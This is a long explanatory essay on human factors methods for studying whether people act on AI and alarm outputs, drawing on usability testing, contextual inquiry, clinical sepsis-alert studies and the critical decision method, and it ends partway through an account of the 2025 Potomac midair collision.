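# Studying how users decide whether to act on AI outputs in operational and safety-critical settings

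## Completing a task and acting on an output

Research into how users decide whether to act on AI outputs belongs to human factors engineering, the work of designing and testing equipment, procedures and jobs around what people can and will do. It covers nurses, pilots, control-room operators and others who work with systems that raise alarms, estimate risks or recommend a next step. These people sometimes understand what the system shows but do nothing, and sometimes act when they shouldn't. Either can lead to injury, even when the screen is clear. But development teams commonly rely on usability tests, which mainly establish whether people can operate the screen.

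### Terms

An *output* is anything a system presents to its user that could change what the user does, such as an alarm, a score, a recommendation or a written comment. A *decision episode* begins when an output arrives and ends when the user responds or fails to respond. When a kitchen smoke detector goes off, the episode starts at the first beep and ends when the cook turns off the hob, opens a window, or checks the toast and carries on with breakfast. Studies in this field count all episodes, including those in which the user does nothing, which are hard to count because inaction leaves few traces.

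*Following* an output means doing what it says or implies, whether or not it is right. A driver who turns into a flooded lane because the satnav route goes that way has followed the output. For warnings, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance from reliance. *Compliance* is acting when the system calls for action, as when a driver stops because the oil light comes on. *Reliance* is taking no precaution because the system is silent, as when a driver changes lanes without looking over her shoulder because the blind-spot lamp is dark. False alarms (calls for action when none is needed) give people a reason to stop complying, and misses (silence when action is needed) give them a reason to stop relying.

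Many AI studies use "reliance" more loosely. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) defines it as the rate at which people replace their first judgement with the AI's recommendation, which is closer to following. The paper distinguishes reliance from adoption, the voluntary and consistent use of a tool.

An *override* is a recorded decision not to follow an output. For example, a banking app warns that a name and an account number do not match, the customer presses "pay anyway", and the bank stores the choice. The record does not show whether she was careless or had just phoned her sister, who had opened the account under the sister's married name. If she had phoned, paying was an *appropriate response*, meaning one that was right given what the user could have known at the time, whether or not it followed the output.

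Most AI experiments use a simpler standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that the common definitions of appropriate reliance depend on whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This is easy to score when the experimenter knows the answers. But a doctor who examines a patient carefully, finds no sign of infection and rejects a warning that proves true two days later would score poorly.

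Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed the records behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Physicians had overridden 355 of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified. The researchers had deliberately picked alerts that physicians often overrode, so the proportion is weak evidence about drug alerts in general, but it does show that an override rate is not an error rate. The study could distinguish overrides from errors because it drew on *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2011), which judges the alert and the response to it separately.

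### What a usability test does

In a task-completion usability test, participants do set tasks with a product, and researchers measure their success, errors, time and satisfaction. The British government's guide *Using moderated usability testing* describes the usual procedure. The team agrees what it wants to learn and recruits actual or likely users. It then writes tasks that should each "set a clear goal", be believable, give no hint of the answer and be hard enough to expose problems. A session lasts 30 to 60 minutes. The moderator puts the participant at ease, explains that the team is testing the service and not the person, and introduces a task in neutral words. The participant works through it while thinking aloud. The moderator mostly watches, steps in if the participant gets completely stuck, and asks at the end about anything unclear. The American government's script, *How to conduct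 a usability test*, follows much the same order.

The scores go back to the international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), which defines usability by three components. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals. Efficiency is the resources, such as time and effort, that they use in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. A second British guide, *Usability benchmarking a website or whole service*, turns this definition into a score sheet that records whether users finished the task, how long they took, and whether they gave up or wrongly believed they had finished. Users then rate on a five-point scale how easy the task was and how confident they are in their answer. The guide advises choosing tasks with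 "a clear correct answer", so that the team can tell success from failure.

Such a test is good at finding outputs that people cannot see, read or operate. The Scottish Government's *How to test usability* lists confusing language, overlong journeys and unnoticed buttons among the problems such tests typically find. In an alarm, the problem might be an abbreviation that staff misread or an acknowledge button that they have to scroll to find. Asking people to think aloud can also reveal wrong ideas about what a product does. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had people attempt three tasks with two commercial AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on a user's behalf. It found five recurring barriers, including mistaken mental models and too much communication from the agent. Staff cannot act on an output they have not seen, so a researcher who wants to know why they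 ignore one should rule out usability faults first.

### What the test leaves out

In an invented case, a chemical plant installs a model that monitors its pumps and can put this message on the control-room screen: "Feed pump 3: bearing failure likely within two hours. Switch to standby pump." The vendor tests the message with twelve operators, asking each to deal with the warning on a replica of the screen. All twelve find it, explain it correctly and switch pumps within a minute. They rate the design 4.6 out of 5. Over the following winter, each of the twelve sees the same message on a night shift, and nine acknowledge it but leave pump 3 running.

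The vendor ran the test correctly, but by asking the operators to deal with the warning, the moderator had already decided that it needed a response. On shift, nobody tells an operator to deal with a warning, and she already has other goals, such as finishing a start-up or not waking a mechanic unnecessarily. In the test, she had no other work waiting and could give the message her full attention. A wrong switch could harm only a replica, and she had never known the model to be wrong.

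ISO's wording partly allows for this. The standard treats usability as an outcome of use in a particular context rather than an attribute of the product, and its definition of "use error" includes a lack of user action. But its definition of usability covers how well users reach *specified* goals, while the operator at pump 3 is choosing between goals.

The conventions of usability testing widen the gap between completing a task and acting on an output. The Home Office's *Using 'cooperative usability testing' with our expert users* (2022) warns that asking users to think aloud can make the research less real, and *Using moderated usability testing* says participants are likely to be less engaged when they work with made-up data. In *Expanding Usability Testing to Evaluate Complex Systems*, Redish (2007) objected to using the usual format where experts do complex work. A typical test is an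 hour or two of short tasks with known answers, whereas in medicine the right answer may emerge only later, and an otherwise good decision is bad if it comes too late. She was writing about open-ended analysis, but her objection also applies to alarms. She wanted to keep the ordinary test, which she thought would often work for single components, but she thought the whole system needed a longer evaluation that was closer to the job.

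There is a little direct evidence that an AI tool's usability does not always predict how people use it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three AI interfaces for treating sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three (F(2,225) = 1.30, p = 0.275), although participants used the AI differently. This does not prove that the interfaces were equally usable, and the ratings measure opinion rather than task completion. Still, a hospital choosing on the ratings alone would have missed the difference in use. Other scores may not help much. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue that trust, reliance and acceptance scores also fail to capture when clinical AI is useful, and they ask for more realistic study set-ups.

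Adding participants would not solve the problem either, because each would receive the same goal. Moving the test to the workplace does not by itself restore the missing conditions, the most important of which are costs, time pressure, interruptions and prior experience.

In the plant, an operator who switches to the standby pump has to send a colleague out to open valves, lose some product, and sign the log for a decision that somebody will question if the bearing turns out to be sound. Leaving the pump alone may do far more harm, but only if the warning is true, and much of that harm may fall on other people. Finding out whether the warning is right takes time and effort and disturbs other work. This is the *cost of checking*, and here it means a trip to the pump with a vibration meter. From all of these burdens, analysts can calculate an *action threshold*, the probability of real failure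 above which switching is worthwhile for the person deciding. On the replica screen the burdens are close to nothing, so almost any warning is worth acting on.

Time pressure arises when people have less time than they need to handle the output properly. Even two hours can be too short. If the start-up needs an adjustment every two minutes and a proper look at pump 3 takes ten, the operator cannot check the pump before deciding whether to switch or carry on, and she no longer has time to read the message as carefully as the test participants did. A usability test records time as a measure of efficiency, but a forty-second completion time does not show what the same person would do with five seconds.

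An operator can forget a message even when she has plenty of time to act on it. Suppose the pump message arrives while she is on the phone about a tank level. She acknowledges it to stop the beeping, intending to come back to it, but then a tanker driver calls from the gate and she never decides what to do about the pump. On another night, she may weigh the pump against the tank and deliberately put the tank first. In both cases, the log shows an acknowledgement and no switch. The test can't reproduce either case, because the message is her only task and the moderator has just drawn attention to it.

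By January the operators also have a history with the model. Mechanics opened the housing after each of the last five warnings about pump 3 and found a worn bearing only once. From this the operators have a rough estimate of 20 per cent for the model's *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of its alarms that are true, even if they have never heard the term. Some of the history is hearsay, such as the story of a colleague who stopped the line for nothing. After enough frequent, irrelevant or false alerts, people may respond less to all of them, a decline known as *alert fatigue*. After a long run of correct outputs, people can also stop checking. Test participants see the message for the first time, and an hour is too short for them to build up a similar history.

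### Older automation and AI

Much of the evidence on these four conditions comes from alarms and rule-based automation, partly because experts have used them for so long, leaving logs and accident reports for researchers to study. In medicine, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that most early decision-support systems were knowledge-based, meaning they applied guidelines that people had drawn up from the literature and local practice. Experiments with AI are newer and often lack real experts or long-term use. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI, and the review found little work on how reliance develops over time.

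Even among the older systems, findings about one kind do not always apply to another. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes decision-support alerts from monitor alarms. Software generates alerts from a rule or a predictive model, while a device generates alarms from a measured patient state, a sensor condition or a technical fault. The two call for different actions, and hospitals configure them differently.

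The experience of one hospital that replaced a rule-based alert with a machine-learning one gives some reason to apply findings about the first kind to the second. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians there about TREWS, the new sepsis warning system. The clinicians found it more reliable than its predecessor, but most could not say how its logic differed, and some assumed that it also checked fixed thresholds. To a clinician deciding whether to act, then, both were alerts that might or might not be right. The study covered a single site where the system was unusually well received, so it supports only a presumption that findings carry over. At least four differences could also overturn that presumption.

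The old sepsis alert fired when a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction, and a doctor could look up which. TREWS combined the patient's history and present condition into a probabilistic risk score. Somebody has to choose a threshold for such a score, and there is no single rule that the patient met or didn't meet.

Free text is further from the alarm model, because counting false alarms and misses requires each output to be either right or wrong. A language model's comment may contain three claims and a suggestion, one of them wrong, and a user may follow only part of it. Researchers must either split the comment into parts or judge it as a whole, and the choice affects the result.

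AI systems may also explain their advice. Raees and Papangelis describe work on cases in which the prediction is correct but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Explanations also take time to read. The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed had little opportunity to explore the display showing which factors drove a score, because they had other work to do.

Finally, a new model version can behave differently from the old one. The TREWS version at that hospital waited for an indicator of organ dysfunction before alerting, a delay the developers had added after feedback from clinicians. A version without the delay could call staff to patients who did not yet look ill, and what staff had learned from the old version would no longer apply. Rule-based systems change too. The Seoul hospital had moved to a different supplier's drug rules, which Park and colleagues give as one possible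 reason their override rate differed from the rate in their earlier study. But a pharmacist can read a revised rule, whereas a retrained model may change its outputs on cases that nobody has listed. A study of AI outputs therefore has to record which version produced each one, or it will average users' responses to two different systems.

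## Observing the work where the output arrives

To find out why nine of the twelve operators left pump 3 running, a researcher can sit in the control room at night and watch what happens when the message appears. An established method for this is *contextual inquiry*, in which a researcher observes and questions people at their workplace while they do their own work. Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt's *Contextual Design* (1998) sets out the method for software designers and bases it on four principles: context, partnership, interpretation and focus.

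Context means going to where the work happens. An operator asked about warnings in a meeting room will probably describe her general practice, such as always looking at the temperature trend first. At the operator's desk, the researcher can ask about the warning that came in four minutes ago, when the operator didn't look at the trend.

Beyer and Holtzblatt model partnership on an apprentice who learns a craft by watching a master at work. The operator does her job, and the researcher occasionally stops her to ask about something she has just done, then lets her resume. They warn against taking on other relationships, such as interviewer and interviewee or expert and novice. Becoming the expert is a risk when the researcher works for the vendor, because the operator may start asking what the colours mean and turn the visit into a training session.

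Interpretation means telling the user what the researcher thinks an action meant, so that the user can correct her. For example, she may at first misjudge why an operator acknowledged a warning and did nothing more.

Focus is the set of concerns the team agrees on before the visit. A researcher studying what happens between a bearing warning and the decision to switch will notice that the vibration meter hangs in a locked cupboard, which someone studying shift handovers would probably miss. A focus can also make researchers miss things, so Beyer and Holtzblatt advise them to widen it when something surprises them.

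### Planning and recording a visit

Researchers first have to decide when to observe. Zhang, Mosier and Subbian (2025), in *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?*, observed nine care teams for 35 hours in two American intensive care units. They were studying electronic records and their built-in alerts, not AI, but their procedure would also suit a study of AI. A six-hour pilot visit showed that teams decided on each patient's breathing support during rounds at about eight in the morning, and that junior doctors started preparing at half past five or six. The researchers therefore began their formal observations with the preparation and ended them when the team had finished its leftover tasks.

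Starting the observations early and finishing late showed that teams made their decisions outside patients' rooms, mostly from handwritten sheets, and often entered the more complicated orders after rounds. For one type of breathing machine, doctors had to complete a checklist on the computer before they could place the order. The hospital had added the checklist for safety, but it appeared after the team had decided. A researcher who had watched only the order screen would have seen doctors interrupted by a checklist and might have blamed its length or wording.

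Observing only day shifts can also mislead the researcher. A nurse interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) explained that at night the doctor does not come to see a patient unless the nurse has raised a clinical concern. A warning sent to that doctor at 3 a.m. may therefore reach someone who has never seen the patient. If the system is already live, the researcher can count its outputs by hour and use the counts to choose a busy shift, a quiet shift and a night shift. She should also observe a shift change, when one person may receive an output that another has to deal with.

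Zhang and colleagues' observer briefly introduced the study and asked a senior doctor which patients might need a decision about breathing support. He then followed the team, took notes and asked questions when he wouldn't be in the way.

A further reason to keep quiet around AI outputs is that an observer who asks about an on-screen warning the operator has not looked at signals that it needs attention, as the moderator did in the vendor's test. The observer should stay silent until the operator has acted or has clearly moved on to something else, note the time, and ask at the next lull. "What was going on when that came up?" is better than "Why did you ignore it?", which assumes that the operator ignored it. Before the first shift, the researcher and the supervisor should agree on when danger requires the observer to speak up. The observer should mark any episode in which this happens,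 because the response is no longer the operator's own.

The observer needs a record of every decision episode, even those where nothing seems to happen. This invented record comes from the chemical plant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Episode 7, Tuesday night shift, control room. Model version 2.3. |
| Output | 02:14. "Feed pump 3: bearing failure likely within two hours. Switch to standby pump." |
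| Work under way | Start-up of the second reactor, with a valve adjustment about every two minutes. The only field operator is unloading a tanker at the gate. |
| Seen? | Yes. The operator turned to the message, read it for about four seconds and pressed "acknowledge". |
| Checked | 02:17. She opened the bearing temperature trend, which had been flat since 20:00. She took no vibration reading. |
| Consulted | 02:19. She radioed the field operator to ask whether pump 3 had sounded rough when he passed it. He said no. |
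| Done | She left pump 3 running and wrote "P3, listen, 03:00" on a paper pad. |
| Asked at 02:45 | The researcher suggested that the flat temperature had settled the matter. The operator disagreed: temperature rises late. She could not spare the field operator to open the valves until the tanker had gone. |
| Afterwards | 03:10. The field operator took a vibration reading, which was normal. Nobody has opened the bearing housing yet. |

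The plant's log contains only an acknowledgement, but the researcher also has a record of a check, a conversation and a plan to look again. The question at 02:45 also kept her from writing down a wrong reason. She has separated what she saw from what the operator told her, and she has not judged whether leaving the pump running was appropriate. If the output had been a paragraph from a language model, she would also have had to note which claims the operator read and which the operator acted on.

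Researchers need to expand their notes while the memory is fresh. Zhang and colleagues typed up and expanded their handwritten notes on the same day. Beyer and Holtzblatt add an *interpretation session*, a team meeting within about two days of the visit. The researcher retells the shift in order while a colleague writes down the important points, and the others ask her what she actually saw. Somebody who knows the plant might object that the field operator cannot hear a bearing over the tanker's pump, so his "no" was weak evidence. After several visits, the team groups the points from all of them. It is useful to group decision episodes first by the stage at which each one ended, since an operator who never saw the warning has little in common with one who checked it and decided to wait.

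### What field studies have found

Whether staff can use an output may depend on conditions its developers never saw. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Google developed the system and describes regular visits over eight months in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system examined photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Previously, nurses emailed most photographs to an eye specialist in batches and waited a week or two for an answer. The system could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

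To keep the system accurate, the developers had made it reject photographs below a certain quality. In the clinics that Beede and colleagues studied, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A rejection was also an output, because it told the nurse to send the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses resented this most when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing the photograph instead of referring the patient. Slow internet connections delayed the other images, and one nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

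*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a separate trial in Thailand, covered 7,651 patients at nine sites and found the system 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. This figure is consistent with all the nurses' complaints, because accuracy compares the system's answers with those of specialists, and a nurse retaking a rejected photograph does not yet have an answer to compare.

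In the interviews, several nurses also said that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and that they hoped to use the system's results as proof. "They don't believe us," one said. So a nurse who welcomes the AI's answer has not necessarily changed her mind because of it, and a study that counted agreement as influence would overstate the AI's effect on nurses' decisions.

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the output usually reached someone who could not act on it. Its Sepsis Watch system uses machine learning to estimate each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour and shows the result as a coloured card. Rapid response nurses watched the cards from elsewhere in the building. When a patient met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk, a nurse read the chart and telephoned the emergency doctor. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine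 Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors, beginning four months after the system went live.

The nurses did more than pass on a score. Some were uneasy about judging a patient from a nearly empty record and waited for more information before they called the doctor. One opened her calls by mentioning tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that she had read the chart. If the doctor was resuscitating somebody, she might have to wait an hour or two to get through. Nurses also found it hard to press a doctor who didn't know them, and thought it would have been easier if they had worked in the same department. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, one of the nurses, Dina Sarro, described being asked why the system had picked out a patient and having no good answer. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*,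 call this work repair, because the new system had disrupted established relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them before it could work.

To the doctors, the same calls were often interruptions. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a nurse would call about an hour later to warn him of an infection he was already considering. He may have been wrong about what triggered the call, since Sandhu and colleagues report his belief, not a test of the model. But if he was right, not responding to the call didn't suggest that he had missed anything.

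A high-risk card therefore starts two decision episodes. The nurse decides whether to phone, and the doctor, perhaps much later, decides what to do about the call. A researcher sitting with only one of them would miss either the doctor's other patients or the chart review behind the call, so the team needs two observers with synchronised watches, one at each end. The Duke interviews are a weaker substitute because they depend on what people remembered and chose to tell, and four of the fifteen participants had helped to design the programme.

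For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) sent two observers to join six critical care teams on morning rounds at four hospitals in one American academic system. A team of four to ten people saw about five to ten patients in two hours. The observers took notes, asked questions when they could, and afterwards interviewed one or more of the clinicians for ten to twenty minutes. They showed no AI outputs on these rounds because they wanted to see how clinicians reasoned about sepsis before introducing any.

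They found that when clinicians were unsure, they often gave a small treatment, such as a little fluid, and watched the patient's response. Clinicians also tended to withdraw treatments one at a time to make sure the patient stayed stable. Suppose an AI system recommended adding a second drug, and the doctor first gave fluid to see whether the drug was needed. An observer who could only choose between "followed" and "did not follow" would record a refusal. She has to stay long enough to see what the doctor does next, or come back and ask.

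The rounds also shaped the second half of the study. Clinicians wanted help with complicated patients, not with decisions that guidelines already settled, so Sivaraman and colleagues chose difficult cases for video sessions in which 25 physicians used working AI displays. In one case, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display mentioning diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. Such a comparison is nearly impossible on a live ward, where no two physicians face the same patient at the same moment. But the physicians in the video sessions had no patient to treat and no team to persuade, and they pointed out that in a real case they would also have decided when and how to reassess the patient.

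The best-known observations of control rooms are older than modern AI. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, studied operators at two nuclear plants with different control-room interfaces and found much the same difficulties at both. There were always changes and signals, most of them unimportant, and the hard part was working out which ones to pursue. This contradicts a common assumption, which Roth describes in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that normal operation is placid and monitoring is mostly a matter of staying alert. The operators had developed ways to make important information stand out and to cut down on meaningless changes.

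For a follow-up study, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, researchers observed eleven operators for about 88 hours at a more modern plant with more automation and computer displays. The operators managed their own workload to keep it within what they could handle. The computer-based control room also seemed to require them to know more about the interface.

These operators were reading instruments and conventional alarms, but the findings probably matter more for AI than for a new gauge. A predictive model adds another stream of messages for people who already sift signals all day. The observer therefore also has to watch during the hours when the model issues no warnings. An operator may have put off other jobs to keep some attention free, or may have a private way of marking the pumps she worries about. Either would affect how she responds to the next warning, but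 an observer who arrived only when the alarm sounded would not see it.

### Structured observation in aviation

Contextual inquiry produces detailed accounts of a few episodes. Airlines use a more standardised method, the *line operations safety audit* (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled flights and record how crews deal with whatever comes up. Researchers at the University of Texas developed it with airlines in the 1990s, and the International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual for it in 2002.

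The observer looks for threats and errors. A threat is something the crew did not cause but has to manage, such as a thunderstorm, a late change of runway or a failed instrument. An error is a departure by the crew from what they or the airline intended. The observer records whether the crew noticed each one, what they did and how it turned out, and also writes an account of the flight in plain words. Later, representatives of the airline and its pilots review the records together and remove entries that the airline's procedures do not support.

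Crews can refuse an observer, the records don't include names, and the airline agrees not to use the records for discipline. Without these protections, pilots would have good reason to follow procedures strictly on the day they were observed and return to their usual practice the next.

An audit can cover hundreds of flights, and a shared form makes them comparable. Audits suit questions such as how often crews act on a particular warning in normal operation. They are less suited to finding out why, because the observer has little chance to question a crew in flight and the form's categories are fixed before she boards. A hospital studying an AI alert could borrow the training, anonymity and joint review, but first use contextual inquiry to find out what belongs on the form, since a form written at head office would have left out details like the paper pad in the plant.

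### Field tests against laboratory tests

Observation is slow and hard to arrange, and usability researchers have argued for two decades about whether fieldwork is worth the trouble. The argument began with *Is It Worth the Hassle?* (2004), in which Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues tested a handheld patient-record system for nurses with six people in a laboratory arranged like a hospital ward and another six in a real hospital. They found 37 usability problems. Of them, 36 appeared in the laboratory and 23 in the hospital, so only one appeared in the hospital alone. The researchers concluded that field testing added very little. Kaikkonen and colleagues reported a similar result in 2005, after 40 sessions with a mobile phone application exposed the same problems in the laboratory and in the field.

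*It's Worth the Hassle!* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) was a direct reply. It compared field and laboratory tests of another mobile system, run in the same way, and found significantly more problems in the field. Some of these, including problems with mental load, appeared only there.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the tests were run. In the 2004 study, the laboratory participants had set tasks, while the nurses in the hospital did their morning work. Nurses doing their ordinary work may never open half the menus, so they won't encounter the problems in them. Nielsen and colleagues removed that difference. Six people in each setting is also a small sample to base a general rule on.

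But both sides were counting faults in a product, not studying decisions about whether to act. Kaikkonen and colleagues doubted that field tests were worthwhile for finding interface flaws, but thought they could be when combined with a study of behaviour in its natural setting. In *Was It Worth the Hassle?* (2014), ten years after their first paper, Kjeldskov and Skov themselves called for longer studies of real use. It makes sense for a team with a limited budget to look for interface flaws, such as unreadable abbreviations, in a laboratory and to use its night-shift observations to study decisions.

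### How observation goes wrong

People may behave differently when watched. An operator who normally silences a warning from across the room may walk over and read it if a visitor is taking notes. Zhang and colleagues told clinicians before each visit that they were studying the use of digital tools, not anyone's performance, but still listed the observer's presence as a limitation. If the system keeps a log, the researcher can test for this effect by comparing response times and the share of warnings acted on during observed shifts with those from similar unobserved shifts. If operators respond much faster when observed, the difference is a measure of her influence, though similar figures would not prove that their reasoning was unaffected.

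Like an observer, the AI programme can change how people work by making them feel watched. One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about picturing the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down, and waiting for their call. The doctor thought this had made people more vigilant. A researcher might wrongly credit the model's predictions with an effect of feeling watched.

Observation can show how operators treat ordinary warnings, most of which are false in this plant, but it will rarely capture a real bearing failure. Suppose that bearing warnings arrive at random, on average once every ten shifts. A researcher who watches eleven eight-hour shifts (88 hours) can expect 1.1 warnings and has a one-in-three chance of seeing none. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, she would have to watch 30 shifts. If only one warning in five is true, she would need about 150 shifts to be equally likely to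 see a true one. Researchers therefore have to study real failures through staged cases and interviews about past events.

Finally, much of how users decide can't be observed. An experienced operator may glance at a warning, remember that the mechanics replaced that bearing on Friday, and dismiss it without moving her hands. To an observer, she seems not to have noticed it. Asking her afterwards helps, but people don't always report their own reasons accurately. In Sivaraman and colleagues' video sessions, physicians often agreed with AI information but denied that it had influenced them. The researchers did not count these cases as influence, which was reasonable but relied on the physicians' own accounts.

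A single observer also tends to notice some things and miss others. One person carried out all of Zhang and colleagues' observations, which made the notes consistent but meant that nobody else could catch what he tended to miss. If two observers watch the same few shifts and compare their records, they can at least find out how often they disagree about whether a user saw an output.

### Inquiry by video call

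A researcher who cannot visit may try to do the same by video. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* reports video interviews, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, with six nurses and nine other clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Each lasted about 45 minutes. Because there was no live work to watch, the researchers wrote two short patient histories, one straightforward and one ambiguous. In the first round, participants also talked through matching records in a simulated version of the hospital's computer system. The interviewers then asked about past alerts and what a future alert should do.

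One clinician recalled often dismissing sepsis alerts just to clear the screen and get on with something else. A nurse complained of alerts triggered by a small rise in heart rate, when the patient might only have gone for a walk with a physiotherapist. Both accounts suggest what an observer should look for, but they do not show how often either thing happened or what the first clinician was trying to do when the alert interrupted.

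*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* describes its methods as modified contextual inquiry and cognitive walkthrough, but the modification removes most of the context. The researchers chose the patients, and each participant had quiet time to think about them. Nobody else needed the bed or the computer, no colleague could interrupt to say that the patient looked fine, and the exercise did not include the paper sheets that Zhang and colleagues saw on every round. The method can still be the better choice when a researcher wants to compare how participants reason about the same cases, or to reach people on several wards without arranging access to any of them.

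A closer substitute is to watch a user's screen remotely during a real shift, with a microphone in the room. The researcher would see the real outputs as they arrive and hear some of the talk around them, but would miss what happens off screen, such as a trip to the pump or a note on a pad. A camera would capture part of that, but in a hospital it would also record patients, and many staff would find it harder to forget than a person sitting quietly in the corner.

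## Reconstructing past decisions from interviews and accident records

A researcher at the chemical plant would have to sit through about 150 shifts to be reasonably sure of seeing one true bearing warning. The operators have already experienced several, so she can ask about those. If she asks why people don't act on the warnings, she will mostly collect opinions. The *critical decision method* avoids this by taking one person through one real decision several times, in more detail each time. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described it in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989), after interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires.

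Many of the commanders said they had recognised the kind of fire and known what to do, without comparing options. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*, in which a person matches the situation to earlier ones, imagines how the usual action would play out, and goes ahead if nothing seems wrong with it. An interviewer who asks an operator "Why did you leave the pump running instead of switching?" therefore invites her to invent a comparison she never made. It is safer to ask what she noticed and what it reminded her of.

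### The four sweeps

In *Working Minds* (2006), Crandall, Klein and Hoffman divide the interview into four sweeps through the same incident, which often take about two hours in total. Suppose the bearing on pump 3 fails one night, 45 minutes after an operator acknowledged the warning. The researcher interviews her two days later.

In the first sweep, the researcher selects an incident. The operator must have made the decision herself, and it should have called for some judgement. She tells the story once without interruption, and the researcher tells it back so that she can correct it. At first she says only that the warning came up, that it is usually wrong, and that she ignored it. A study of only nights like this one would be lopsided, so the researcher should also pick incidents from the log in which an operator switched pumps for nothing, or left a pump running and was right.

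In the second sweep, they build a timeline and look for decision points, which are moments when the operator could have done something else or began to see the situation differently. Doing nothing can also be a decision point. The researcher should bring out the log only after the operator has given her own order of events, and should mark which entries come from memory and which from the record. Here the operator had not mentioned opening the status page for the standby pump, but the log shows that she did so four minutes after the warning, so she had not simply ignored the message.

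In the third sweep, the interviewer goes back to each decision point and asks what she saw, knew and wanted. The interviewer learns that the standby pump's inlet valve had stuck the week before. She was afraid that if she switched and it stuck again, she would lose both pumps in the middle of a start-up. She did distrust the model, but that did not decide what she did, and a more accurate model might not have changed it.

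In the fourth sweep, the interviewer changes one fact at a time, asking whether she would have switched if the valve had been sound, or if the message had given a probability of 90 per cent. Her answers are guesses about what she would have done, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the interview, but they suggest which conditions are worth varying in an experiment.

The following questions, adapted to outputs, cover the last two sweeps.

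| To find out | Ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the output reached her | "What first told you that something might be wrong? Where were you looking when the message came up?" |
| Cues | "What did you see or hear in the next minute? Was anything missing that you would have expected?" |
| What she made of it | "What did you think was happening to the pump at that point?" |
| Experience | "Did it remind you of an earlier warning? How did that one end?" |
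| Goals | "What else were you trying to get done just then?" |
| Alternatives | "Could you have done anything else? Did you think of it then, or only since?" |
| Checking | "What would have settled it for you, and how long would that have taken?" |
| What if | "If the temperature had been rising, what would you have done? What would a new operator have done?" |

A log can show that an operator responded after an AI output, but not that the output caused the response. For example, an operator who responds to a warning about a bearing may have already heard it grinding, in which case she learned nothing new from the warning.

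### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Accident investigators do similar work with better records and, often, fewer witnesses. On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), draws on voice and data recorders from both aircraft, tower radio, radar, and interviews with the controllers. No pilot survived, so any account of what they were thinking is an inference.

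Two warning systems were in use that night, both older than modern AI. The tower's *conflict alert* sounds a tone and flashes a label on the controller's radar display when software detects that two aircraft may come too close. The airliner carried a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It can issue a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that alerts the pilots to look for another aircraft, or a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

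The collision happened at 20:47:59.

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner, 6.5 nautical miles away and circling to land on runway 33. Because of poor reception, they do not hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot says he has the traffic in sight and asks to keep clear of it by eye. The controller approves. |
| 26 s | The conflict alert starts in the tower. The controller is finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter. |
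| 20 s | The controller asks the Army crew whether they have the airliner in sight. |
| 19 s | The airliner's crew get a traffic advisory at about 450 feet, while turning towards the runway. |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. Somebody in the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the instruction. |
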